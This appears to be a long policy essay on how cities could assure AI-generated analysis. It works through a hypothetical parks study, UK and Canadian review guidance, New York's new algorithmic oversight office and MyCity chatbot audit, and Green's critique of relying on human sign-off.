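All analysis needs some assurance, but a simple calculation that will barely influence a decision doesn't justify months of checking. The Government Analysis Function lists ten factors for deciding how much assurance is needed. A finding needs more checking if an error could do serious financial, legal or political damage, if the method is complex or untried, if the public will be affected, or if the decision rests on that finding alone. It needs less if it is one part of a broad body of evidence. The time and money available also count, so a poorer department may reasonably do less.

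These factors conflict for the tree finding. Subtracting 800 complaints from 1,000 is very simple analysis, but the city has only just started using the agent, and the budget request depends on this one number. The precision of the claim also matters, because "complaints fell" would take less time to check than "spending reduced complaints by 20%".

Under the book's guidance, the analyst then judges the risk from how much damage an error would do and how likely one is. The analyst usually can't change the damage, which depends on the decision, but can make an error less likely by adding checks. A department shouldn't tolerate high risk if it can add checks, drop the analysis or transfer the risk. It can tolerate medium risk if the commissioner agrees. Here the parks director would again give that agreement, which is fine for a decision about where to send a crew but less so for a bid for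 money.

The book advises that analysis serving many purposes may need more assurance than any single decision would justify. This applies to Boston's agents because they follow the same built-in instructions for every employee who uses them. A mistake in those instructions will affect studies of trees, potholes and library hours, each too small to deserve much attention. So a city should check the instructions much more thoroughly than it checks a typical finding. For shared models, the book suggests a steering group with senior people from each main group of users, which a data office could run.

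For repeat runs, the book recommends concentrating on versions, data and settings. This suits a forecasting model, which does the same calculation every month with new numbers. It would be a mistake to treat each of an agent's findings as a repeat run, because the agent chooses a new method when it gets a new question, and the choice of method was the main thing wrong with the tree study.

### Black boxes, stage by stage

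A department still has to assess the risk of a black box in the same structured way as it would for any other analysis. The AQuA Book says this is harder, because the department has to find the right mix of experts and work out which safeguards are possible.

At scoping, the commissioner and the analyst should discuss whether an AI model suits the problem. They might cover data protection law, the organisation's skills, its internal governance and regular tests that the model still works. If the analyst decides to use AI later, the approver may have to revisit the project's governance. When a parks director already has an AI agent open on the screen, nobody would naturally stop to ask whether it suits the problem.

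Most of the advice concerns design. If people can't see how a model reaches its answer, they have to rely more on a sound plan and on domain experts to examine the output. The analyst should define the situation and the prediction, assess the data (including the data behind any pre-trained model), search the literature for suitable methods and record the reasons for choosing one. For a model the department trains itself, the analyst would usually build it with one part of the data, validate it with another and test it on a third part not used in the design. A pre-trained model needs a different test, such as comparing its answers with known correct ones. The analyst should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, a maintenance plan, and review by an ethics committee or outside academics.

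The guidance has little detail on the analysis stage. The analyst carries out the planned verification, checks that the automatic tests work, and may try the model under live conditions. At delivery, the approver is responsible for confirming that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical issues. The approver may want provisions for regular review, and the commissioner may get periodic reports on the model's "health". A model trained on old data can get worse as the world changes, an effect known as data drift.

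Some of this is hard to apply to a one-off question. The parks department didn't train the model, so it has no data to hold back for testing, and a report on the model's performance next year won't help with this year's budget. But the central idea still applies, because an assurer can run several tests without knowing how the language model works.

The assurer can first check the input data, for example whether the 311 file covers both full years. The assurer can then read the agent's code (static analysis) and run it to look for failures (dynamic analysis). The agent's reasons for choosing its method stay hidden, but the assurer can probe that choice by asking the agent the same question ten times in different words. If the answers range from 3% to 20%, the single figure in the budget request was partly due to chance.

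The assurer can also give the agent a case with a known answer, which the book recommends for complex methods. An analyst could make up a 311 file in which tree complaints fall by the same amount everywhere, mark ten neighbourhoods at random as having received extra money, and ask what the money achieved, when the correct answer is nothing. An agent that credits the spending with the fall in complaints will probably make the same mistake with the real file. The test takes perhaps an hour to set up, and the data office could reuse it for every study of the same kind.

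Finally, people who know the subject can judge the output. The crew supervisor who remembers the power company's pruning doesn't need to understand the model or the code. There is experimental evidence on whether assurers catch errors with such tests.

### The tree study with four people

Suppose the parks director had followed the book from the start. As commissioner, the director would have had to explain that the figure was for next year's request for money. That purpose would have changed the question from whether complaints fell to whether more spending would make them fall further.

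The next step is to name the analyst. The agent will do nearly all the work, but it can't hold the role, because a person must be accountable for it. Boston's policy also leaves responsibility with the employee who used the tool. Here that is the director, who would then be both analyst and commissioner, which the book allows for quick or simple work. But the analyst has to design the approach, test it and explain its limits, and a director who only typed in a question has done none of these. A better choice would be a planner in the parks department who has had some training, puts the question to the agent and is prepared to defend the answer. The people who wrote the agent's instructions are more like a contractor. The book holds the commissioning department accountable for a contractor's analysis, and there seems to be no reason to treat an agent from another office differently.

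The planner writes a short specification covering the decision, the deadline and how accurate the answer needs to be (good enough to tell 3% from 20%, say). The planner then has to produce a design. An agent disrupts the usual order by designing and running the study within the same few minutes, so the planner can ask it to propose a plan and stop. An analyst in the data office, acting as assurer, reads the plan and replies that it needs similar neighbourhoods that got no extra money to compare with, and that somebody should talk to the crews.

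During the analysis, the planner keeps logs. The Government Analysis Function describes an assumptions log that records each assumption, its effect and reliability, when and why somebody made it, and who signed it off. A decisions log does the same for choices, and a data log lists the data. One entry for the tree study might be the assumption that "trees" covered the same complaints before and after the city replaced its 311 system. The planner would have to mark its reliability as low and note that an error in it could explain the entire drop.

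The agent's record of its queries can't replace these logs, because it doesn't show who accepted each choice or why. To fill in a log, the planner has to adopt or change each of the agent's choices, which is probably the most useful thing about keeping one.

The assurer now reruns the code, tries the reference case and reports errors to the planner, who corrects them. If the planner switches to a more advanced statistical method, the assurer has to consider whether they are still qualified to check it. When both are satisfied, they attach an assurance statement, a brief description of the checks and the known limits. It could be as short as this:

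> A data office analyst reran the code and found no errors. Complaints fell 20% in the ten neighbourhoods and 17% in similar ones. The change of 311 system may account for part of both figures. The power company pruned trees in four of the ten neighbourhoods during the same period. The study does not support the claim that spending reduced complaints by 20%.

The approver reads the statement and the logs, questions the planner and decides whether the work is fit to go into the request. If it goes in, the director has to use it within its stated limits, so the 20% can't appear in a press release without them. The statement is required even when the deadline is short, and it must disclose if there was too little time for proper checks.

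### Where the CDO fits

A CDO could be either the assurer or the approver in this scheme. As assurer, the CDO (or more likely an analyst on the staff) examines the study's technical work and reports what is wrong with it. As approver, the CDO decides whether somebody else's examination was thorough enough.

For the budget request, the data office should be the assurer and the budget director the approver. The budget office has to read the request anyway, has the authority to send it back, and has no particular stake in trees. The assurance statement would then work like the CDO's note on a disputed finding, but with set contents and a known reader. For routine questions, such as where to send graffiti crews, a trained employee in one department could produce the analysis, a colleague in another could check it, and the CDO could approve it. That would leave the data office more time for harder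 cases.

If the data office ran the agent for the parks department, it is the analyst, and the book's rule bars it from assuring its own work. This is the main attraction of defining roles instead of offices. The same CDO can be the right reviewer for one finding but not the next, depending on who did the analysis.

### Canada ties review to the system

Canada's federal government also requires independent review, but of AI systems rather than findings. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether somebody gets a permit or a benefit. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the testing of systems, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

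A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. The weighted answers produce a score that sets an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, level 1 systems need no peer review. The department must consult at least one outside expert at levels 2 and 3, and at least two at level 4, who write at least two independent reports. The experts can come from any level of government, a university, a civil society organisation, a private firm or an advisory board that the Treasury Board Secretariat specifies.

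The guide is much stricter than the AQuA Book about who counts as independent. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant work experience. They must disclose any part in designing the system, any personal or professional ties to the department, and any payment for the review. Ideally they come from outside the department. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use, and the senior official responsible for the programme sees the report together with the department's response.

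Canada has also removed an easier way to satisfy the requirement. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let a department do so by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed removing that option, and the current guide doesn't offer it.

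A city might want to copy two features of the Canadian scheme. First, the reviewer starts by checking the department's answers to the questionnaire and stops if they look wrong, because a department that understates the impact would get a lighter review. Under the AQuA Book, the analyst and the commissioner settle the level of assurance in the specification, and the assurer may look at it but doesn't have to. Second, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, safeguards don't lower a system's impact level, so a level 3 system stays at level 3 however good the department thinks its safeguards are. The British method instead judges the risk that remains after checking, so a confident analyst can argue that the existing checks are enough.

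None of this would apply to the tree study, though. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists research and programme evaluation as out of scope because they don't affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It invites but does not require departments to comply for systems that support policy decisions. The directive would apply to an agent that summarised a resident's file for an official deciding on a benefit, but not if the same agent told a minister that a whole programme had failed.

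Even for systems within scope, the reviewer assesses the questionnaire and the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". This is a review of the tool, and a more thorough one than most cities do. A city could sensibly use the Canadian method to review an agent before letting employees use it, and the British method to review the findings they then produce.

### Can a city make it work?

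The independence rule is hard to staff because it requires two people who understand the analysis, and a small city may have one or none. The AQuA Book says that reviewers can be hard to find even in central government. It suggests setting up networks of analysts who check one another's work, partnering with another department, or paying an academic, a contractor or the Government Actuary's Department. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most critical models. The energy department trains people on a deliberately sabotaged model, and some of them go on to check work in teams that have no assurer.

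Cities could adapt most of these. A few neighbouring cities might share an assurer, or a university might lend one. The Canadian guide warns that two departments reviewing each other's work can appear to be exchanging favours. Three cities could avoid this by reviewing in a circle, with each checking the next one's work. AI also helps a little by freeing a city's only data analyst to check work instead of producing it. But the employee who used the agent must then be able to answer for the analysis, and a one-day course on responsible AI may not be enough for that.

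A second difficulty is that the scheme relies on offices that exist in British central government. Each department has an accounting officer who answers to Parliament and, below that officer, a senior official who is accountable for the quality of analysis. The UK Government suggests only that other public bodies "might find this standard useful". In an American city, a mayor or city manager would have to create the duties by executive order and name someone to enforce them. Otherwise the four roles would exist only on paper, and a busy department would assign them to the same two people every time.

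Compliance is uncertain even where the rules do apply. The Government Analysis Function describes assurance as now "part of the fabric of good practice", but its evidence is mostly good examples that it chose itself. The Department for Education has developed a test of the maturity of quality assurance in nine areas, which organisations use to grade themselves. The same department's quality assurance failed to detect an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team's openness about the mistake. That is a good way to handle an error, but the case also shows that a large department with its own analysts and a formal process can miss a serious one.

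Canada seems to have had similar doubts about whether departments follow its directive. The government's 2024 consultation draft proposed that the responsible official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would also monitor how departments applied the directive.

As part of the British approach, UK departments should publish a list of their business-critical models and the purpose of each at least once a year, leaving out a model only for a documented reason. A city could do the same for the findings behind its larger budget requests and add the names of the analyst, the assurer and the approver. A council member could then see whether anyone had checked the tree study, and whether that person reports to the parks director.

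## The case for an independent oversight office

A parks planner and the data office analyst who checks the planner's work usually answer to the same mayor. When a finding could embarrass that mayor, a city may want a reviewer whose job doesn't depend on the mayor. It may also want its AI tools examined by someone who didn't buy or build them. New York City has been trying to set up independent review since 2018, and in November 2025 its council passed a law creating an office to do it.

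### Why the council wanted a separate office

Jennifer Gutiérrez chaired the council's technology committee and sponsored the law. In StateScoop's *New York City Council passes landmark AI oversight package*, she said Mayor Eric Adams's administration had been piloting AI services without being forthcoming about the contracts or about whether anyone was checking the tools for bias. She concluded that oversight "had to be separate" from the city's technology agency.

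That agency is the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which Adams set up in January 2022 by merging the city's technology operations. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes how he gave it both oversight of the city's technology and the authority to build projects itself. OTI went on to write the city's guidance on AI. It also built the MyCity chatbot, which answered questions from business owners and became well known, mostly for its mistakes. Having built the chatbot, OTI has an obvious reason to judge it favorably.

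In a press release on the vote, the New York City Council made a different complaint, accusing OTI of issuing "guidance without standards" and of overseeing agencies "without any real authority". Agencies could ignore OTI's advice, and independence does not fix that. A separate office may still lack binding powers, which a city could instead give to a unit inside its technology agency. The sponsors wanted both independence and authority, and they may have got more of one than the other.

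OTI had objected to the bill at a hearing in October 2024. Its witness, Alex Foard, warned that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the process OTI was developing to assess the risks of AI projects, and said the new office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). Gutiérrez asked how the objection fitted with the mayor's support for a similar state bill (citymeetings.nyc, *Discussion of Intro 199 and the proposed Office of Algorithmic Data*, 2024). OTI had an interest in keeping the work, but its worry about starting again was fair, since New York had already started again more than once. However, state auditors found eighteen months after the hearing that OTI was still developing its risk assessment, so there was less for the bill to dismantle than Foard had implied.

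### From task force to officer to agency

New York City's first attempt at oversight was a task force, which the City Council created through *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018). Automated decision systems (ADS) are computer programs that make decisions or help people make them. The task force's three leaders all worked for the city government, according to its report (ADS Task Force, 2019). The chair directed the Mayor's Office of Operations, one co-chair came from the Commission on Human Rights, and the other, Kelly Jin, was the city's chief analytics officer and ran the mayor's data analytics office. An official much like a CDO therefore helped design New York's oversight from the start.

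The task force was slow. It took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to produce a report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. At the task force's suggestion, Mayor Bill de Blasio issued an executive order in November 2019 creating an algorithms management and policy officer. Engadget (2019) described an officer who would develop guidelines and advise on algorithm policy, with help from a committee of public members and another of city officials. The post was in the Mayor's Office of Operations, whose director had chaired the task force.

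De Blasio had created the officer's post by executive order, so Adams could cut it in 2022 and move its duties to OTI without asking the council. The risk of such a change is probably the best practical argument for establishing a reviewer by law, and it applies equally to a CDO whose duty to review findings depends on a mayor's memo.

By then the New York City Council had tried disclosure instead. It passed *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022) in December 2021, and the law took effect the next month without the mayor's signature. Local Law 35 requires every agency to report once a year on the algorithmic tools it has used, but it doesn't require anyone to judge them.

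In October 2023, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) published an AI Action Plan, which Gutiérrez called "words on a page." OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes the plan as 37 actions under seven initiatives. A spokesperson told Route Fifty that OTI had "addressed" 35 of the actions, which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to finishing a policy.

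On 25 November 2025 the council passed the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act, a package of three bills. The bill creating the new office passed 48 to 0. *Local Laws of 2025* (intro.nyc, 2025) lists the bills as Local Law 188, which creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability; Local Law 193, which provides for standards; and Local Law 195, which requires a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed.

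### What the new office can do

The office's central task is the pre-deployment assessment, a review of an AI tool's risks before an agency starts to use it. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which summarises the bill the council passed, the office will also analyse tools that agencies already use and run a public website where people can comment on or ask about a particular tool. It will set up a complaints procedure, take "corrective action", and send summaries of its assessments to the council and the mayor.

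Local Law 193 requires the office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use "public-impacting" AI, according to the New York City Council. The sponsors describe these standards as mandatory and expect them to cover privacy, transparency, tests for fairness and independent evaluation. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council in October 2025 that the bills didn't specify the standards or the criteria for an audit. The office will therefore have to write most of the rules itself before it can find violations.

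The public list changed as the bill moved through the council. The first draft would have listed the tools approved for agencies to use, who approved each one, and when an agency stopped using it, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024). The final bill calls for a list of systems that the office has assessed, so a tool on the list may not have passed its assessment.

The sponsors call the office independent. Under the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* as introduced, the mayor appoints the director and can appoint other staff. That version sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on the reasons for removal, though the mayor must find a replacement within 90 days. The commissioner of the city's information technology department, which Mayor Eric Adams had merged into the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), sets up the office after consulting the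 commissioner of investigation. The council amended the bill before passing it, but its press releases and intro.nyc's summary don't mention any other way of choosing a director. OTI also testified to the council in March 2026 about when the office would open.

On this evidence, the office is independent of the agencies it reviews but not of the mayor. It is a real improvement on OTI for judging whether the health department's new model treats patients fairly, but much less of one if the mayor has announced the model at a press conference. An official whom the mayor can dismiss is in roughly the same position as a CDO, and in one respect is worse off, because a small oversight office does no other work that is useful to City Hall.

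It is less clear whether the office can block a tool. The bill as introduced gave it no such power. The director would analyse the tools and data that an agency provided, report the findings to that agency, and recommend good practice. The final version added corrective action, which might mean anything from retraining staff to switching a system off. The mandatory standards should also help, because an agency that skips a required test is breaking the law. But the council's descriptions of the package don't mention an express veto, which would have settled the question.

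The office also has no duty to review single findings. The complaints procedure comes closest to creating one. As first drafted, it covered any outcome of an agency's use of a tool that might be unlawfully discriminatory, so a family could ask the office to investigate its own case. The parks director's 20% figure is misleading, but nobody would bring such a complaint about it, because it doesn't discriminate against anyone in an obvious way and few residents would ever hear of it.

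One of New York's existing tools shows how much a pre-deployment assessment leaves out. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child welfare agency, has a model that forecasts how many cases each borough will have over the next 12 months. ACS runs it every quarter and uses the forecasts, together with attrition rates and team sizes, to decide where to send newly trained social workers. Each forecast is AI-generated analysis that informs a decision, but a pre-deployment assessment would examine the model and its tests only once. If a policy change later made the Bronx forecast far too low, the office would not be reviewing it, and ACS staff would have to catch the error themselves.

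### What agencies disclose

Local Law 35 provides the best public record of what there is to oversee. OTI collects the agencies' answers and publishes them in a yearly report. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
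| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

This growth is partly real and partly the result of better reporting. In 2024 OTI asked 24 more offices to take part, including the council, according to citymeetings.nyc. For the 2025 report, it added questions about how much autonomy each tool has and how often staff use it, after sessions in Queens libraries that drew 10 to 30 people each. The health department disclosed the most tools, with 17. OTI, which runs the disclosure process, disclosed eight of its own, one of the larger totals.

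A tool counts only if it uses AI, predictive analytics or a similar method to make or help make policy decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. Foard told the council that not every use of AI qualifies. Agencies seem to interpret these criteria quite differently. The 2025 report includes ChatGPT, which, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), some mayoral offices used for tasks such as drafting emails. Yet 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, including the departments of buildings, finance, sanitation, and parks and recreation. The finance department probably uses predictive analytics for something that affects the public.

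Suppose New York's parks department had produced the tree study. Its AI agent would easily meet the first test and probably the second. Whether it would meet the third is arguable, since a bigger tree budget for ten neighbourhoods affects the services people get there. If the department decided that the agent qualified, the next annual report would list it and describe its purpose and data. The 20% finding would not appear anywhere, and the council would already have voted on the budget.

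Disclosure still lets outsiders ask better questions. ACS reports that its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 child welfare investigations a year, and that a model identifies the children most likely to suffer severe harm. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. ACS seems to regard this as a safeguard, because caseworkers might treat a family differently if they knew it had a high score. According to StateScoop, the news site The Markup reported in 2025 on what appears to be the same tool and objected that parents, their lawyers and even caseworkers didn't know about it. Both are reasonable reactions to the same design choice. An annual list can't settle the disagreement, but an oversight office would be well placed to do so.

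### How things stand

The city's budget for the current year includes $1.4 million for six employees of the new office, which was due to open by June 2026. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed, but City Hall said work on it was moving ahead. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reported that the city had announced nothing further about the office's plans by the end of August.

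Later news has covered other subjects. McDonough's *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (2026) reported that the leading companies made a poor impression at the council's October hearing on AI. On 18 November, Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) described New York as one of the few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, and took its figures from the Local Law 35 report. A year after the council's vote, the visible results still came from the disclosure law.

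The delay doesn't necessarily mean that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, is hostile to the idea. He is personally wary of AI, and Gutiérrez said that the city's chief technology officer, Lisa Gelobter, seemed "genuinely excited about guardrails." New administrations are often late in setting up offices that the previous council designed. But the law set a deadline, and nobody seems to have faced consequences for missing it. Agencies may conclude that they can miss the new office's deadlines too.

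The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has audited how the city manages AI without the office. He is elected statewide, so he doesn't answer to the mayor. His first audit, in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 at agencies including ACS, the police and the education department, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". He recommended that the city adopt a single AI framework, find the gaps in its existing policy, and put policies in place to govern AI effectively.

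DiNapoli's office published its follow-up on 27 August 2026 and found that OTI had only partly carried out all three. The auditors credited OTI with defining AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening a steering committee and starting a process for assessing risk. But as of April, that process was still under development and agencies took part on a "consultative or voluntary basis". OTI also had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, written data-quality procedures or monitored accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns.

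OTI replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to its latest disclosure report, which lists a record 86 tools, but listing tools is not the same as assessing them. The audit period ended in April, two months before the new office was due, so the findings measure what voluntary oversight achieved in three years, not the effect of the GUARD Act. They do support the sponsors' complaint that agencies had guidance but no obligation to follow it.

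### What outside auditors can find

New York already had an independent reviewer in the city comptroller, an elected official with a staff of auditors. The comptroller's office has done some of the most useful checking of AI in any city government. On 30 December 2025, in the last days of the Adams administration, it published its audit of MyCity, a website that was supposed to let residents apply for every city service in one place. OTI had spent more than $100 million on the project. MyCity's chatbot was a small part of it, but the auditors' work on the chatbot is the closest thing in New York to an outside review of an AI system's output.

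The auditors asked the chatbot twice how a business should dispose of its trash. The first time, it replied that it had no information, and the second time it gave a detailed answer. They then tried small changes in wording. A question about summer camps that ended "for kid 5 year old" got nothing useful, while "for 5 year old kid" got a full reply. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language. OTI's own weekly report for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent answers.

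The auditors also examined OTI's claim that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. They found that OTI had divided by roughly the number of prompts it had recorded an answer for, not the number of questions people had asked. When they divided by questions asked, accuracy in August ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. OTI had also left out answers that it had itself marked as having "Room for Improvement". Even if OTI's arithmetic was correct, the figure didn't validate the chatbot, because a business owner wants to know how often a question gets a correct answer.

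The auditors and OTI also disagreed about how to measure complaints. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of whom gave it a thumbs down. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while OTI preferred a figure of about 2.25%. Both figures seem to come from roughly the same ratings, since 50 is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. OTI's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, as the auditors objected. But the auditors' figure is also flawed, because people who get a bad answer are probably more likely to rate it. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong. The auditors' repeated questions are better evidence of that, though they were not a random sample either.

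This work required people who were willing to ask what total a percentage was based on and who would suffer no consequences if the answer embarrassed OTI. It didn't require inside knowledge of the model. New York's data office, OTI's Office of Data Analytics, might have found the work harder because, according to the audit, it was one of the three divisions that oversaw MyCity.

The audit also shows the weaknesses of outside review. Its findings came more than two years after OTI launched the chatbot in September 2023, although users had reported wrong answers early in 2024. The auditors asked for planning documents repeatedly over six months and never got adequate ones. OTI then disagreed with all seven recommendations, and the comptroller could not make it comply. The election of a new mayor ended the chatbot. In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable", cited it as an example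 of waste under Adams, and got rid of it. The audit may have helped, but a new mayor with a budget gap already had reasons to scrap his predecessor's chatbot.

An outside audit in the Netherlands had a quicker effect. From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and it called in people with high scores for investigation. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which reports to the city council and not to the executive, reviewed the city's use of algorithms in 2021. It found that some of the model's data, such as language skills, risked producing biased results, and that residents could hardly tell whether an algorithm had flagged them. The city stopped using the model that year.

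Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and tested it. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. Their findings support the court's warning about the risk of bias and add measurements of how such characteristics changed the scores. They also suggest that auditors should ask for the model as well as documents about it. Even so, Rotterdam had scored people for about four years before it acted, and stopping the model did not by itself help those already sent for investigation.

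### Distance against access

When the GUARD Act passed, John Paul Farmer, New York's chief technology officer under de Blasio, raised practical questions about the office in an email that Route Fifty quoted. He asked whether City Hall would empower it, whether it would take part in the key decisions and approvals, and whether its reviews would be fast enough for the agencies. He also asked whether there would be room to experiment, especially when little was at stake.

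An independent office could probably review tools quickly enough. The number of tools that agencies reported rose by 31 in 2025. If the office had to assess that many before deployment, six employees would handle about five each a year, or more if some of them were assigned to complaints or the website. A light procedure for low-risk trials, as Farmer suggests, would help. Outside review need not even slow agencies down. The council complained in its press release that under the old arrangements agencies were on many occasions unable to deploy tools at all, so a clear answer from the office in six weeks would be an improvement on no answer from a technology agency.

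The office would receive too many findings to read properly, let alone to rerun the analysis behind them. If each of the 58 agencies used an AI agent to produce just one important finding a week, the office would receive about 3,000 a year, or 500 for each employee.

An outside reviewer also knows less about an agency's data than the agency does. The bill as introduced lets the office analyse only what an agency provides, so a reluctant agency can easily limit the review by providing little. The MyCity auditors faced that problem for six months. Even a cooperative parks department might not think to mention that the 311 system had changed its categories, and an auditor who didn't know about the change wouldn't know to ask.

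Authority is harder to judge, because distance from City Hall can reduce it. The office can affect decisions only if City Hall lets it take part in them, and City Hall will be more willing to include a reviewer it trusts. Elected comptrollers are at the other extreme. No mayor can dismiss them, but they can't stop anything either. They also have their own political interests, since city comptrollers sometimes run for mayor, and an ambitious auditor may be inclined to find fault. Publishing the method along with the result, as the MyCity auditors did, protects against this by letting readers redo the calculation.

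All this suggests giving outsiders a narrower job than reviewing everything. An independent office could assess the riskiest tools before use and check a sample of findings after agencies have used them. Each year it might pick 20 from a published list of the findings behind large budget requests, half because the stakes were high and half at random, since choosing only by risk would miss errors where nobody expects them. Six people could do this work. The data office would still check findings beforehand. But a CDO who wrote "promising but preliminary" about the tree figure would know that an outside reviewer might rerun the comparison the next year and publish the 3% result.

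The exception is a finding on which the mayor's reputation depends. A director appointed by the mayor is the wrong person to check such a finding, and a check after the budget vote comes too late. The council could ask the comptroller's auditors to check it before the vote. An audit of a $100 million project takes many months, but rerunning one comparison between neighbourhoods should take a few days if the auditors have the data, the agent's code and the log of assumptions. The ordinance would need to give them a right to all three within, say, ten working days. Without a deadline, the parks department could do what OTI did and not send the documents.

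## The case against relying on human sign-off

In every arrangement so far, a person reviews an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it. Whether that person is the CDO, an assurer or a city auditor hardly matters if they can't spot mistakes. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly can't, and that governments do harm by writing rules that assume they can.

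Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score. This is a form of output review. He does want much more human review of the tools themselves.

### What governments ask of the human

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each one relied on.

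| What the policy requires | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that a machine makes alone | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token human step |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, for high-impact systems | People tend to override algorithms at the wrong times |
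| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

Boston's AI policy, which leaves responsibility with the employee who used the tool, is close to the second group. The AQuA Book's independent assurer is closer to the third, though the book describes the assurer's work in far more detail than Green found in any of the seven.

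Green first argues that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and researchers have found it in experts as well as novices. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. People also reject good advice, so their overrides often make decisions worse. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Green also thinks the job is badly conceived. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

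Showing people more of the working doesn't reliably help. In studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and a transparent model left people less able to detect its errors. Logs and readable code may therefore not solve the problem. Green does mention one result in favour of human review, in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare algorithm's errors.

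If reviewers can't do the job, requiring their sign-off gives false assurance. Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges at sentencing consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and the court's worries return if it does.

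Requiring human sign-off also shifts blame to the person who uses the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible, since they had chosen the system. A parks planner who signed off the 20% figure could likewise be blamed for a fault in the agent's instructions, which somebody else wrote.

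Green argues that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to tools that are unjust no matter how accurate they become, and his main example is police facial recognition. That argument has little bearing on a study of street trees, because hardly anyone thinks it unjust to count complaints about trees. But the points about false assurance and blame still apply.

### Testing the reviewers before relying on them

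Green wants to put the burden of proof on agencies by requiring them to write a report before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. He doesn't want them to let algorithms run without a human.

The report would first justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, whether to use the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm can handle most of a decision that needs little discretion, and too much human involvement could even make the decision worse. People should decide alone if the algorithm is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion. If only one of these is true, they should still decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

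The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. It would run experiments with lay participants, which are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do the job. If the results were good, it could start using the algorithm but would keep monitoring, for instance by tracking overrides. The agency's report would also need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

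New York's pre-deployment assessment covers the tool, whereas Green would test the reviewers as well. A city could not run such a test for every question an employee types, but it could run one for an agent like Boston's and try out the sign-off procedure at the same time.

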